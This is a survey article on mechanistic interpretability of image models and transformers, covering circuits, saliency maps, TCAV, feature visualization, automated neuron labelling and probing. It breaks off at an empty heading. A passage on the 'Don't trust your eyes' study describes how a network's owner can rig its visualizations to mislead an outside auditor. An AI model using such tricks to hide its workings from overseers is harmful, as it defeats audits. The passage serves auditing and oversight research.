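# Mechanistic interpretability of vision models and transformers: methods, evidence and what they add to trust

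## What mechanistic interpretability studies

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to work out how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Researchers examine the network's weights, which are numbers set during training and then fixed, and its activations, which are numbers that change with every input. The field began with programs that classify photographs and now includes the transformers behind large language models. It exists because nobody writes the rules that these systems follow. A training procedure adjusts the weights in small steps until the outputs match a large set of labelled examples. This can produce a network that recognises zebras without giving engineers a description of how it does so.

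### From pixels to a label

The basic unit of a network is the neuron. It takes in a set of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and applies a simple non-linear function to the total. In many image networks that function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces any negative total with zero. For inputs x₁ to xₙ, weights w₁ to wₙ and bias b, the neuron's activation is

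a = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Inputs with positive weights excite a neuron, and those with negative weights inhibit it. Neurons are arranged in layers. The first layer takes the pixels as input, and each later layer takes the activations of earlier layers. The last layer produces a score, or logit, for each possible label, and the network chooses the label with the highest logit. A layer's activations form a vector in a space with one dimension per neuron, and a direction in that space is a particular weighted combination of neurons.

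A convolutional network applies the same small grid of weights at every position in the image, so a neuron that responds to stripes does so wherever they appear. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) traces how neurons in InceptionV1, a convolutional classifier from 2014, combine simpler features into more complex ones. One early layer contains neurons that respond to curved boundaries with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each responds to a different orientation, and together they cover the full circle. These neurons take input from simpler curve detectors in earlier layers through five-by-five grids of weights. The positive weights in these grids lie along a curve, so a neuron fires when small pieces of curve line up into a larger one. Deeper in the network, Olah and colleagues found dog-head neurons that combine eyes, snout, fur and tongue, and a car neuron that responds to windows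 at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom.

A vision transformer (ViT) instead cuts the same photograph into square patches, turns each patch into a vector and adds a second vector that encodes the patch's position. One extra vector, the class token, represents no patch, and the network uses it to produce its answer at the end. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads move information between positions, and an MLP block, which contains the neurons, processes each position separately. Joseph (2024), in *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems*, points out that every patch can draw on every other patch, whereas a word in a typical language model can draw only on the words before it. This makes the direction of information flow harder to follow in images.

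Neither part of a layer overwrites the vector it works on. Each computes an output and adds it to the running total, for which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, use the name residual stream. In a transformer of twelve layers, the class token ends up as

z = z₀ + A₁ + M₁ + A₂ + M₂ + … + A₁₂ + M₁₂

where z₀ is its starting value, A₁ is what the attention heads of the first layer added and M₁ is what the first MLP block added. The logit for "zebra" is the dot product of z with a fixed vector of weights, u. (This leaves aside the bias and a normalisation step that rescales z.) A dot product with a sum equals the sum of the dot products, so

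zebra logit = u·z₀ + u·A₁ + u·M₁ + … + u·A₁₂ + u·M₁₂

and every component has its own share of the score. The attention terms split further, because a layer's attention output is the sum of its heads' outputs, and each head's output is a weighted sum over positions. One can therefore ask how much a single head contributed by way of a single patch.

In *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023) applied this split to CLIP, a model that matches images with captions and classifies a photograph by comparing it with phrases such as "An image of a zebra". When they replaced the direct contribution of every MLP block with its average over many images, accuracy in the largest of their three models fell only from 77.95 to 76.30 per cent. They could do the same to all but the last four attention layers with little loss. However, an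 early MLP block also changes what later heads receive, and the experiment left that indirect route intact. The sum is exact, but it accounts only for each component's direct contribution to the answer.

### Where the term came from

Chris Olah coined the phrase "mechanistic interpretability" while at OpenAI. It first appeared publicly in the Circuits thread, a series of articles that OpenAI researchers published in the online journal Distill between March 2020 and April 2021. According to *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), Olah wanted a name that distinguished the study of circuits from heatmaps of important pixels, which made up most interpretability work at a time when machine learning mostly meant image classification. The first article in the series, *Zoom In*, compared the project to early microscopy and proposed spending thousands of hours studying individual neurons and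 the connections between them. It made three claims, which Olah and colleagues called speculative: that networks consist of understandable features, that weights connect these features into understandable circuits, and that similar features and circuits form in different networks, for which they had only anecdotal evidence.

Elhage and colleagues gave the first explicit definition of mechanistic interpretability in December 2021, describing it as reverse-engineering a network's computations, much as a programmer might reverse-engineer a compiled program. A compiler turns source code with named variables into a binary, a long run of machine instructions without names or comments. Someone who has only the binary must work out what each location in memory stands for and what the instructions do to it. *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (Olah,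 2022) compares a network's weights to the binary, its architecture to the processor that runs it, its activations to the memory, and a neuron or direction to a variable. A weight means nothing until one knows what the activations at its two ends represent, just as y = x + 5 means nothing until one knows what x and y are.

The comparison between networks and programs also suggests why mechanistic interpretability might be feasible. Nobody can run a classifier on every possible image, because the number of images grows exponentially with the number of pixels. But a network's weights, like a program's code, are a finite description of what it does on all inputs, including those nobody has tried. Olah also concludes that understanding a network should be at least as hard as reverse-engineering a large, complicated program. It may well be harder, because programs usually keep one thing in one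 place in memory and networks often do not. For example, InceptionV1 contains a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Such polysemantic neurons probably arise from superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons.

### How wide the term has become

Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four current uses of "mechanistic interpretability". The strictest covers only research that identifies causal mechanisms between input and output in terms of the network's internal representations. A looser technical use covers any study of a model's internals. The other two uses are cultural. One refers to the work of a particular community, which grew up largely around concern about the risks of advanced AI, and the other refers to interpretability research as a whole.

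The cultural uses grew out of a divide between two groups of researchers. Language researchers had been probing hidden layers and analysing neurons since about 2016. When the Circuits researchers turned from vision to language in 2021, they brought new energy and their own blogs and forums, and the established researchers complained that the newcomers were rediscovering old methods. The resulting boundaries were sometimes odd. For example, Saphra and Wiegreffe cite a popular guide by Neel Nanda, a leading figure in the newer community, that counted activation patching as mechanistic but left out the paper to which he attributed it.

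Some researchers have tried to tighten the definition again. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), an explanation qualifies only if it concerns the network itself, refers to things that exist inside it, traces causes step by step and could turn out to be false. But the field still shares no formal definition of a "mechanistic description", according to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026). A study described as mechanistic may therefore report a tested cause or only a correlation, and the reader has to check which.

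### What different methods would report about a zebra

Suppose a network correctly labels a photograph "zebra". A saliency map is the older way to explain the decision. The simplest kind takes the derivative of the zebra logit with respect to each pixel, which measures how much the score would change if that pixel changed slightly, and displays the result as a heatmap. The map might highlight the animal's flank. But the same pixels contain stripes, black-and-white contrast and the outline of a horse's body, and the map does not show which of these the network used.

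Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, give an example of this ambiguity. Their network identified a bird, the Northern Flicker, and the heatmap marked its head, with its black eye and red stripe, as the most relevant region. The heatmap did not show whether colour or shape had mattered. When they divided the relevance among the network's internal channels, they found that the most relevant single feature was a dotted texture on the bird's body, so someone with only the heatmap would probably have guessed wrong. Saliency maps may also be unreliable. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, point to earlier work in which networks with randomised weights produced maps similar to those of trained networks, which casts doubt on whether the maps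 show what a network has learned.

Kim and colleagues proposed asking about a concept instead of a pixel, and stripes on zebras were their leading example. Their method, TCAV, works as follows. The researcher gathers photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs, records the activations that both sets produce in one layer, and trains a linear classifier to tell them apart. The vector v at right angles to the classifier's boundary is the "striped" direction. The researcher then computes how much the zebra logit h would rise if the layer's activations f(x) moved slightly along that direction:

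S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

The score is the fraction of zebra photographs for which S is positive. Any set of pictures yields a direction, even if it is meaningless, so Kim and colleagues typically repeated the training 500 times against different random photographs and kept only concepts with consistent scores. Stripes mattered for zebras, and *FastCAV* (2025) reports the same result using a faster method to find the direction.

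TCAV can name a concept that the heatmap left unnamed, but the researcher has to think of the concept first. It also does not show how the network detects stripes or what it combines them with. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, distinguish concept-based methods, which start from a human idea and search for it in the activations, from mechanistic work, which starts from neurons and connections and builds upward. A mechanistic account of the zebra classification would identify the neurons or directions that respond to stripes and to a horse-like body, show how earlier edge detectors feed them, and give the weights through which they raise the zebra logit. It would also let researchers predict how far the logit should fall without the stripe feature and how the network should respond to a striped sofa.

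### Features, circuits and the two kinds of analysis

In mechanistic interpretability, a feature is a property of the input that the network represents with a neuron or a direction in activation space. This definition is not fully settled. Olah objects that "property" tends to mean one that humans have a name for, which would exclude features people do not understand. But if any function of the input counts, "car or cat" is as good a feature as "car". He leans towards defining features as the independent units that a representation divides into, or as the things that would each have their own neuron if the network had enough neurons.

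A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that carries out a particular behaviour. In InceptionV1, the components are features and the connections are the weights between them; in a transformer, the components are often whole attention heads and MLP blocks. In *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026), a circuit is the subgraph of a vision transformer responsible for recognising one class. The method identifies the connections between components because a list of neurons alone would show what information the network encodes but not how that information moves through the network.

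Researchers study both in two ways. In non-invasive analysis, they record the network's activations as it runs, or read its weights, without changing the network. In invasive analysis, they alter activations, connections or weights and measure how the output changes. Bereska and Gavves call these two approaches observation and intervention.

If a layer's activations can be used to predict whether a photograph shows a cat or a dog, that information is present in the layer. But Sawant and Krejčí (2026) stress in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* that its presence does not explain how the network uses it. Later layers may not use it at all. To find out whether the information affects the output, one has to change it. Joseph altered the activation of a single attention head at the class token, and the network's answer switched from "tabby cat" to "Border collie". The head therefore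 made a difference for that photograph. Joseph lists as an open question whether it does the same job in other pictures of cats and dogs.

Researchers need a large network's weights and recorded activations to decide where to intervene, because it has too many components, and combinations of components, to alter them all. The weights can also suggest the result of an intervention. By Olah and colleagues' test, anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change after an edit to its weights. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) presents intervention as the step that turns interpretability into a causal science, but this undersells what researchers learn from weights and recordings.

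### What the work is for

One aim is scientific. For example, InceptionV1 contains neurons that respond to fine texture on one side of their field of view and smooth areas on the other, apparently to detect the edge of an object against a blurred background. Olah and colleagues had not expected such a detector, and some neuroscientists suggested to them that brains might contain it too.

The second aim is better design. Engineers who know what a component does can repair or remove it, or build the next network differently, with less trial and error. For example, Gandelsman and colleagues made CLIP classify birds more accurately by removing attention heads that carried misleading cues.

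The third aim, grounds for trust, requires the most complete explanation. A classifier can score well on a test by relying on the backgrounds of its photographs, and nobody could tell this from the score alone. Sawant and Krejčí similarly worry that training can make a language model behave well on the surface without guaranteeing that its underlying reasoning is safe. Knowing the mechanism could give a reason to expect good behaviour on untested inputs, but only if the explanation leaves out nothing important. Olah and colleagues reported many smaller weights whose role they did not know even in curve detectors, which are among the best-understood neurons in any network. A biologist could accept that gap, but someone deciding whether to rely on the network would need to know what those weights do on an unusual input.

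## Choosing inputs and finding what excites a neuron

A neuron has an activation only while the network processes an input, so what researchers can learn about it depends on the inputs they choose. A neuron that detects stripes will not activate on a collection of portraits. If every striped thing in a collection is a zebra, the neuron will seem to detect zebras, and researchers would need images such as striped shirts or plain horses to tell the difference. Researchers mainly use four kinds of input: natural images ranked by activation, samples from the whole range of activations, artificial stimuli such as gratings, and images that an optimisation procedure creates for a particular neuron.

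### Natural images and the rest of the range

The simplest procedure is to run many photographs through the network, record one neuron's activation for each, and look at the photographs with the highest activations. In a convolutional network, researchers usually treat a whole channel (the same small grid of weights applied at every position) as one unit and average its activations over the image. If the top nine photographs all show dog heads, the obvious conclusion is that the unit detects dog heads.

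That conclusion can be wrong even when the pattern is clear. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, ranked sentences in this way for BERT, a language model from 2018. Among 164,246 questions from the website Quora, the ones that most excited neuron 221 in the last layer were about the meaning of songs. Among 58,645 sentences from Wikipedia, they were reports of events that began with a date. Among 198,085 sentences from novels, they described characters taking a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of a briefcase or pocket. Someone with only one of these datasets would have given the neuron a simple label, but a different one for each dataset.

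Neuron 221 was typical. The researchers read 25 top-ten lists from randomly selected neurons, mixed with lists of random sentences, without knowing which were which. They agreed on a pattern in 80 per cent of the neurons' lists and 14 per cent of the lists of random sentences. They found an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron across four datasets. But they also found patterns in 82 per cent of the lists for random directions, which are arbitrary combinations of neurons. A clear pattern is therefore weak evidence that a neuron is a meaningful unit.

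Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion largely to the geometry of BERT's activation space. Each dataset occupies its own region of that space, so the most extreme sentences in any direction lie in a different place for each dataset. BERT also puts similar sentences close together, so sentences at the edge of a region tend to resemble one another. Bolukbasi and colleagues advise testing every interpretation on several datasets. They studied only BERT, but the same advice seems sensible for vision models, because photograph collections are also narrow samples of what can be photographed.

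Top-ranked inputs also leave out most of a neuron's behaviour. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024) examined 100 random units in ResNet18, a convolutional classifier, and found that units may match different concepts at different activation levels. In *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024), images from the middle of the activation range revealed a known bias in a model that the top images did not. They included mislabelled examples and counterexamples to the bias, which the researchers used to retrain the model. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) reported that different concepts tend to occupy different parts of a single neuron's range in language models, which bears on the dispute over polysemantic neurons. Sampling from several levels takes little extra work, since the network has already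 processed every image.

### Gratings as controlled stimuli

Two photographs differ in many ways, so it is hard to tell which difference a neuron responded to. Researchers can reduce this ambiguity by using pairs of photographs that differ only in whether an object has been painted out. Neuroscientists who study vision often go further and use gratings, patterns of parallel light and dark bars. A grating has few properties, and the experimenter can change each one separately.

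Mohan, Naganoor and colleagues (2026), in *IRIS*, studied vision transformers using gratings, which are images of parallel bars. Cells in the primary visual cortex, the first cortical stage of vision in mammals, respond to edges at particular orientations. It was unclear whether transformers would develop a similar code, because each cell responds to only a small part of the scene, whereas a vision transformer can mix information from the whole image in its first layer. The researchers combined 36 orientations, four phases (positions of the bars) and five spatial frequencies (how closely the bars are spaced) to make 720 images. They ran these through unmodified models and recorded activations at nine relative depths, from the first block to the last, to compare models with different numbers of blocks.

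Their main measure, the representational similarity score (RSS), shows how far a layer organises the gratings by orientation. For every pair of gratings i and j, they compared the difference between the activation vectors with the difference between the orientations:

RSS = corr(1 − cos(aᵢ, aⱼ), d(θᵢ, θⱼ))

Here, a is the layer's activation vector averaged over patches, θ is the orientation, and d is the angular distance, with 0° and 180° counted as the same. A high correlation means gratings at similar angles produce similar activations.

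A second measure applies to single units. If r(θ) is a unit's response to orientation θ, after subtracting its lowest response, its selectivity is

OSI = |Σ r(θ)e^(2iθ)| / Σ r(θ)

Each response can be drawn as an arrow whose length is r and whose direction is twice the orientation. If a unit responds equally to all orientations, the arrows cancel out and the score is 0. If it responds to only one, the score is 1. To test whether a score could be due to chance, the researchers shuffled the orientation labels many times and counted a unit as selective only if at most about 5 per cent of the shuffles matched its score. About one in twenty unselective units would still pass this test. In most of this analysis, the units were features from sparse autoencoders rather than individual neurons.

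In most of the models, RSS rose in the early layers and then fell, much as orientation selectivity in primates peaks in the primary visual cortex and declines in later areas. The training method made a large difference. The DINO models, which learn from images without labels, kept a strong orientation code to a relative depth of about 0.6. In AIMv2, which learns by predicting the next item in a sequence, the code had collapsed by 0.1. In MAE, which learns to fill in missing patches, RSS was still rising at the last layer. Model size mattered much less. Within every family except AIMv2, small and large models had nearly identical curves. Selective units were about as sharply tuned as cells in the visual cortex, with half-widths of roughly 15° to 40°.

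Mohan and colleagues conclude that the training method matters more than data or architecture. However, they directly checked the effect of data only in models trained to match images with text, so their other comparisons may still mix the effects of data and training method. They also found that a linear readout could recover orientation with a score above 95 per cent at every layer, even where RSS had fallen. Those layers had kept the information but were no longer organised around it, so someone using RSS alone could easily have concluded that the network had discarded orientation.

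The measure may help in choosing which layer to start retraining from. When the researchers adapted six models to nine visual tasks, the best starting layer was at or very near the peak in RSS for all six. But gratings are very unlike the images these models usually process, and the study did not test whether a unit that prefers vertical bars on a blank background responds to something else in a photograph of a street.

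### Images made by optimisation

Researchers can also create an image to excite a chosen neuron, a technique known as feature visualization. Dumitru Erhan and colleagues proposed it in 2009, and *Feature Visualization* (2017) helped to make it popular. The aim is to find the image x* that maximises the neuron's activation a(x), minus a penalty R(x) for looking unnatural:

x* = argmax [a(x) − λR(x)]

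The number λ sets the strength of the penalty, which might, for example, discourage sharp differences between neighbouring pixels. The procedure resembles training, except that the weights stay fixed and the pixels change:

1. Start with an image of random noise.
2. Shift, rotate or rescale it slightly.
3. Run it through the network and compute how a small change in each pixel would affect the objective.
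4. Change the pixels in the direction that raises the objective.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the activation is high enough or stops rising.

An image optimised without the penalty and the random shifts often looks like noise to a person, even though it excites the neuron strongly. Adding them may make fur, wheels or eyes visible. An optimised image can separate what drives a neuron from whatever else is in a photograph, such as the grass behind a dog. But people choose the penalty partly because it produces images they can recognise, so the clarity of an image partly reflects the penalty as well as the neuron.

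Researchers developed most of these techniques on InceptionV1. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) still knew of no generally accepted method for vision transformers. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes one candidate, MACO, which constrains the strength of the image's spatial frequencies. *VITAL* (2025) reports cleaner images than MACO's, which often repeat the same pattern throughout. It acknowledges that every method, including its own, struggles with complex spatial arrangements.

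A related technique, feature inversion, reconstructs a real photograph from a layer's activations. This shows what the layer kept from that photograph, whereas feature visualization shows what excites a unit. In *Understanding Transformer-Based Vision Models via Modular Feature Inversion*, Rathjens, Reyhanian and colleagues (2024) trained networks to do the reconstruction. When they recoloured objects, a standard ViT preserved the new colours throughout, while DETR, a transformer that locates objects, shifted them towards the objects' typical colours.

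### When visualizations mislead

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed that the owner of a network can make its visualizations display almost anything. They added a small classifier to InceptionV1 that distinguished photographs from visualizations with 99.49 per cent accuracy. Their circuit passed on the activation of a feather neuron when the input was a photograph and that of a doughnut neuron when it was a visualization. The combined neuron therefore responded to feathers in photographs, but its visualization showed a doughnut. When they replaced the visualizations of the whole last layer, the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent.

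Another method, which needed no classifier, relied on the fact that visualizations usually excite neurons far more than any photograph does. The researchers added units to a ResNet-50 that stayed inactive below the level of excitation that visualizations produce. All 512 units in one layer then had nearly identical visualizations, and the model's accuracy did not change. An outside auditor should therefore not rely on visualizations of a model whose developer may have something to hide.

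Few developers are likely to go to this trouble, so a test on an unmodified InceptionV1 matters more. Geirhos and colleagues compared the activations caused by a class's visualization with those caused by photographs of the same class. Through the first two thirds of the network, the activations for a cat visualization were about as similar to those for cat photographs as the activations for unrelated photographs were. The similarity rose only in the last third. The network evidently computes the "cat" output differently for the visualization than for photographs of cats.

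They also proved a limit on what anyone can infer from a neuron's maximum and minimum. Suppose someone knows which images excite a neuron most and least, along with the two activations, and wants to predict its response to a new image. Guessing the midpoint of the two activations will be wrong by at most half the neuron's range. Without knowing more about the neuron, no rule can guarantee a smaller error, or even guarantee correctly predicting whether the response is closer to the maximum or the minimum. For example, a neuron that responds most strongly to an image of a dog might respond to nothing else, or it might respond almost as strongly to cars.

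The theorem is a worst-case result. It rules out a guarantee for an arbitrary network, but visualizations of networks trained on photographs could still be informative most of the time. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using them to explore a network, not to confirm what a neuron does. Experiments with people are needed to measure how much they help in practice.

### How well people can predict a neuron

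*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) reports the first such test on a network's intermediate layers. Participants saw some images that strongly excited a channel in InceptionV1 and some that weakly excited it, then chose which of two new photographs would excite it more. They were right 82 per cent of the time when the examples were optimised images, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. When the examples were ordinary photographs, which the researchers had intended only as a baseline, participants were right 92 per cent of the time and answered about 3.7 seconds faster.

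Photographs also did better when participants saw a single example, by 73 to 65 per cent. Experts did no better than lay people. Scores were slightly higher for channels that researchers had picked for their clarity than for random ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. The experiments were small, with 10 and 23 participants, but the second replicated the first. They were also designed to be easy, with the two new photographs taken from opposite ends of the channel's range.

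Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on nine models to find out whether larger models or larger training sets make individual units easier to understand, perhaps because a large network has room to give each feature its own neuron. They tested 767 units and collected more than 130,000 responses from online workers, but found no such effect. With photographs as examples, scores were around 80 per cent for all the models, and none was easier to interpret than InceptionV1, which was almost a decade old. The newest designs, ConvNeXt and a vision transformer, did worse. Training a ResNet-50 to resist adversarial images improved the scores for optimised examples, but photographs were still more helpful.

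The researchers also ran a harder version of the test on two models, drawing the new photographs from slightly less extreme parts of the activation range, beginning with the 99th percentile. Accuracy fell sharply when the examples were photographs and came close to chance when they were optimised images. Participants had apparently learned to recognise the images that activate a unit most strongly without learning how it responds to others. This result applies to single units, however, and features that lie along combinations of neurons could be easier to understand.

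Tests like these are expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that covering all of InceptionV1's roughly 7,000 units would cost about $25,000, and they released their data to help others build automatic measures. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) offers several such measures, including how clearly a unit's example images share a theme and whether they contain several distinct themes. Its user studies compare these measures with human judgement.

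### Labelling neurons automatically

A person can look at top images for a few hundred neurons, but a modern network has many thousands. *Network Dissection* (2017) automated the work using Broden, a dataset in which people had marked the pixels that belong to particular objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. The method keeps only the places where a unit's activation is unusually high, which gives a mask M, and compares them with the places C that people marked for each concept:

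IoU = |M ∩ C| / |M ∪ C|

The unit receives the label with the highest score. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) gives typical settings, in which the mask contains the top 0.5 per cent of activations and a unit counts as a detector if its score exceeds 0.04. This threshold is low, since a unit can pass even if the two masks overlap on only about 5 per cent of their combined area. The method also cannot find a concept that is missing from Broden.

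CLIP-Dissect, from 2023, removed the need for labelled pixels. It runs a set of images through the network and records the neuron's activation for each. It then uses CLIP to score how well each image matches each word in a list, and picks the word whose scores best follow the neuron's activations. Anyone can add a word to the list, but the result depends on CLIP's scores as well as the choice of images.

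Newer methods use language models to propose labels. *LINE* (2026) does this over repeated rounds without any training, and covers recent vision transformers. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) adds comparison images to the strongly activating ones, and extends the approach to skin-lesion classifiers. In *MICLIP*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) criticise most earlier work for assuming that a higher activation means a concept matters more to the network. A neuron can help produce an answer even when its activation is negative. Their method learns a map from a layer's activations into CLIP's space, using both the input image and the network's predicted label. Including the prediction should help when the network makes a mistake, because the image alone would then give the wrong explanation. The learned map is still correlational, and they test it by changing the units it identifies.

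The labels these methods produce need checking, and a neuron's top images are not enough for this, because "animal" fits every photograph in a dog neuron's top nine. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) brought 19 evaluation methods into one framework and tested whether their scores change when a concept's labels are incomplete or contain extra entries. Many common methods failed, including those that use only highly activating inputs. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) asked people to judge images beyond those that activate a neuron most. Choosing these images more efficiently cut the labelling cost about 30-fold, and with the study's other improvements the estimated total fell from $108,000 to $720. Of the five labelling methods compared, Linear Explanations, which describes a neuron as a weighted combination of concepts, clearly performed best.

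*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) tests a label by generating images of the proposed concept and measuring how many push the neuron into the top 1 per cent of its usual range. This could expose a label that fitted only the original dataset. But *Do CNNs Internally Represent Real and Fake Images Differently?* (2026) found that in up to 95.9 per cent of pairs, the generated image excited the relevant neurons less than the real one did. A correct label might therefore fail because of the image generator. Shortcuts in public evaluation data, including text snippets from the web, can also inflate a label's automatic score, according to *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026).

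### Stating which inputs a result covers

*Calibrated concept profiles* (Wilam, November 2026) proposes a more thorough remedy for the dependence on datasets. A neuron's response to a concept varies between inputs, so any summary of it describes a particular population of inputs. Wilam argues that researchers should state that population, measure how much the result changes when they resample from it, and check the method before using it.

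He tried this on OpenCoder-1.5B, a language model for code with 147,456 MLP neurons. To find the neurons that respond to Python's "for" loop, he generated three sets of prompts. Set A contains loops, with variable names, nesting, length and nearby statements drawn at the rates found in 253,398 public Python files. Set B contains the word "for" in other roles, such as inside a comment. Set C is ordinary code, which supplies each neuron's usual mean μ₀ and spread σ₀ at a given kind of position. Each activation x becomes

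z = (x − μ₀) / σ₀

and the neuron's entry in the profile is its average z over set A minus its average over set B. An entry of 2 means that the neuron responds to the loop by two of its usual spreads more than to the word alone.

Wilam then generates the prompts a second time and repeats the measurement. It uses the distance between the two profiles as a unit of noise for judging any other difference. Wilam runs nine checks before any interpretation, and two of them can stop the process. These two require the real profile to be clearly larger than one computed after shuffling the A and B labels, and larger than one computed from two halves of the same set.

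Across 188 Python constructs, the two profiles agreed closely, with a median cosine similarity of 0.986, and both decisive checks passed on the 31 constructs where Wilam could run them. A label such as "the 'for' neurons" would still be misleading, because the neurons that respond most to "for" depend on how it is used. The top 5 per cent for "for" in a loop overlapped by only about a quarter with the top 5 per cent for "for" in a list comprehension, a compact way to build a list. Chance would give an overlap of 5 per cent, and repeated measurements of the loop alone gave 87 per cent.

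The method measured how much the results depend on the inputs but did not remove that dependence. Changing the mix of surrounding code moved the typical profile by 2.34 noise units, more than twice the effect of generating new prompts. For eight compound statements, including loops, Wilam failed to match the neighbouring code in sets A and B as closely as he had planned, so the profiles of those statements partly reflect the neighbouring code. The method can test only concepts that someone has already named, and he has applied it to one model and one programming language. An image version would need to vary backgrounds, lighting and neighbouring objects at known rates, which is much harder than generating lines of Python.

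## Reading information out of activations with probes and lenses

Labels for single neurons can miss information that a layer spreads across many of them. Probes and lenses instead read the whole activation vector, without changing it. A probe is a small classifier trained to detect one property, such as whether a photograph shows a cat. A lens uses the network's own output weights to turn an activation into a ranked list of words, so researchers don't have to choose a property in advance. Both methods can detect information that the network never uses.

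### Linear probes and their controls

To find out whether a layer distinguishes cats from dogs, a researcher runs labelled photographs through the unchanged network and records the layer's activation vector h for each. The researcher then fits a matrix of weights A and a vector of constants b so that

p = softmax(Ah + b)

gives a high probability to the correct label. (Softmax turns scores into probabilities that add up to 1.) Finally, the researcher tests the probe on photographs that played no part in the fitting. TCAV finds its "striped" direction with the same kind of classifier.

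A high score on new photographs rules out simple overfitting, but the probe may still have learned much of the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, showed how to check for this. They trained probes to predict parts of speech from ELMo, a 2018 language model. As a control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. The random tags are unrelated to grammar, so a probe can learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

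A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on parts of speech and 71.2 per cent on the random tags, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8 per cent, a selectivity of 4.5, so it could have reached its part-of-speech score largely by memorising. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy. ELMo's first layer gave slightly better accuracy than its second, but the second gave higher selectivity, at 31.4 points, so the first layer's small lead may only mean that words are easier to identify there.

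*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need controls but objects to this one. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, depending on the sentence, but in the control task it always has the same tag. The best strategy for the control task is therefore pure memorisation, which makes the task rather different from real part-of-speech tagging.

Later researchers have designed controls for the specific shortcuts a probe might use. For example, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would lead to a correct answer when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffled the labels among activations from the same position.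 All 50 main probes beat this control, by an average of more than 0.26 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

### Information that the network does not use

Even a selective probe shows only that the information is present. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested whether networks also encode properties that are useless for their task. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For one version of the training data, they kept only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense never varied and could not help with the task.

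A probe could still recover tense from one such network with 82.8 per cent accuracy, compared with 82.9 per cent for a network trained on the same amount of ordinary data and 50 per cent for guessing. Much of the information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which had already been trained on other text. When the researchers started from random word vectors instead, a similar probe's accuracy fell from 82.5 to 61.4 per cent, still above chance. In a synthetic task, the networks even encoded properties that the researchers had added to the data as random noise.

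Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, went further and removed the information to see whether BERT's word predictions changed. They trained a linear probe on BERT's last layer, deleted the directions it relied on, and repeated this on what was left until a new probe did no better than always guessing the most common label. They then passed the altered activations to the part of BERT that predicts words. Because any deletion can do damage, they also deleted the same number of random directions for comparison.

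| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Word prediction, unaltered (%) | After deleting random directions (%) | After deleting the property (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependency | 76.0 | 94.1 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 | 94.1 | 56.5 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 94.1 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5 | 94.0 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 94.0 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
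| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 94.0 | 93.9 | 94.3 |

Part of speech clearly matters for predicting words. Phrase boundaries do not seem to matter, although a probe can find them easily. The result for grammatical dependency is harder to interpret, because the procedure deleted 738 directions and left almost nothing of the activation. Across the six properties, probe accuracy was almost uncorrelated with the effect of removal, but six properties are too few to establish much about the general relationship.

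The phrase result also has limits, because BERT may have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer needed them by the last. BERT could also see the words it was predicting in this experiment. When Elazar and colleagues hid those words, as in BERT's training, removing phrase boundaries lowered its accuracy by between 0.8 and 1.5 percentage points, slightly more than removing random directions did. The method also removes only information that a linear probe can find. A high probe score is therefore a reason to run an intervention, but should not count on its own as evidence that the model uses the information.

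### Splitting a logit into contributions

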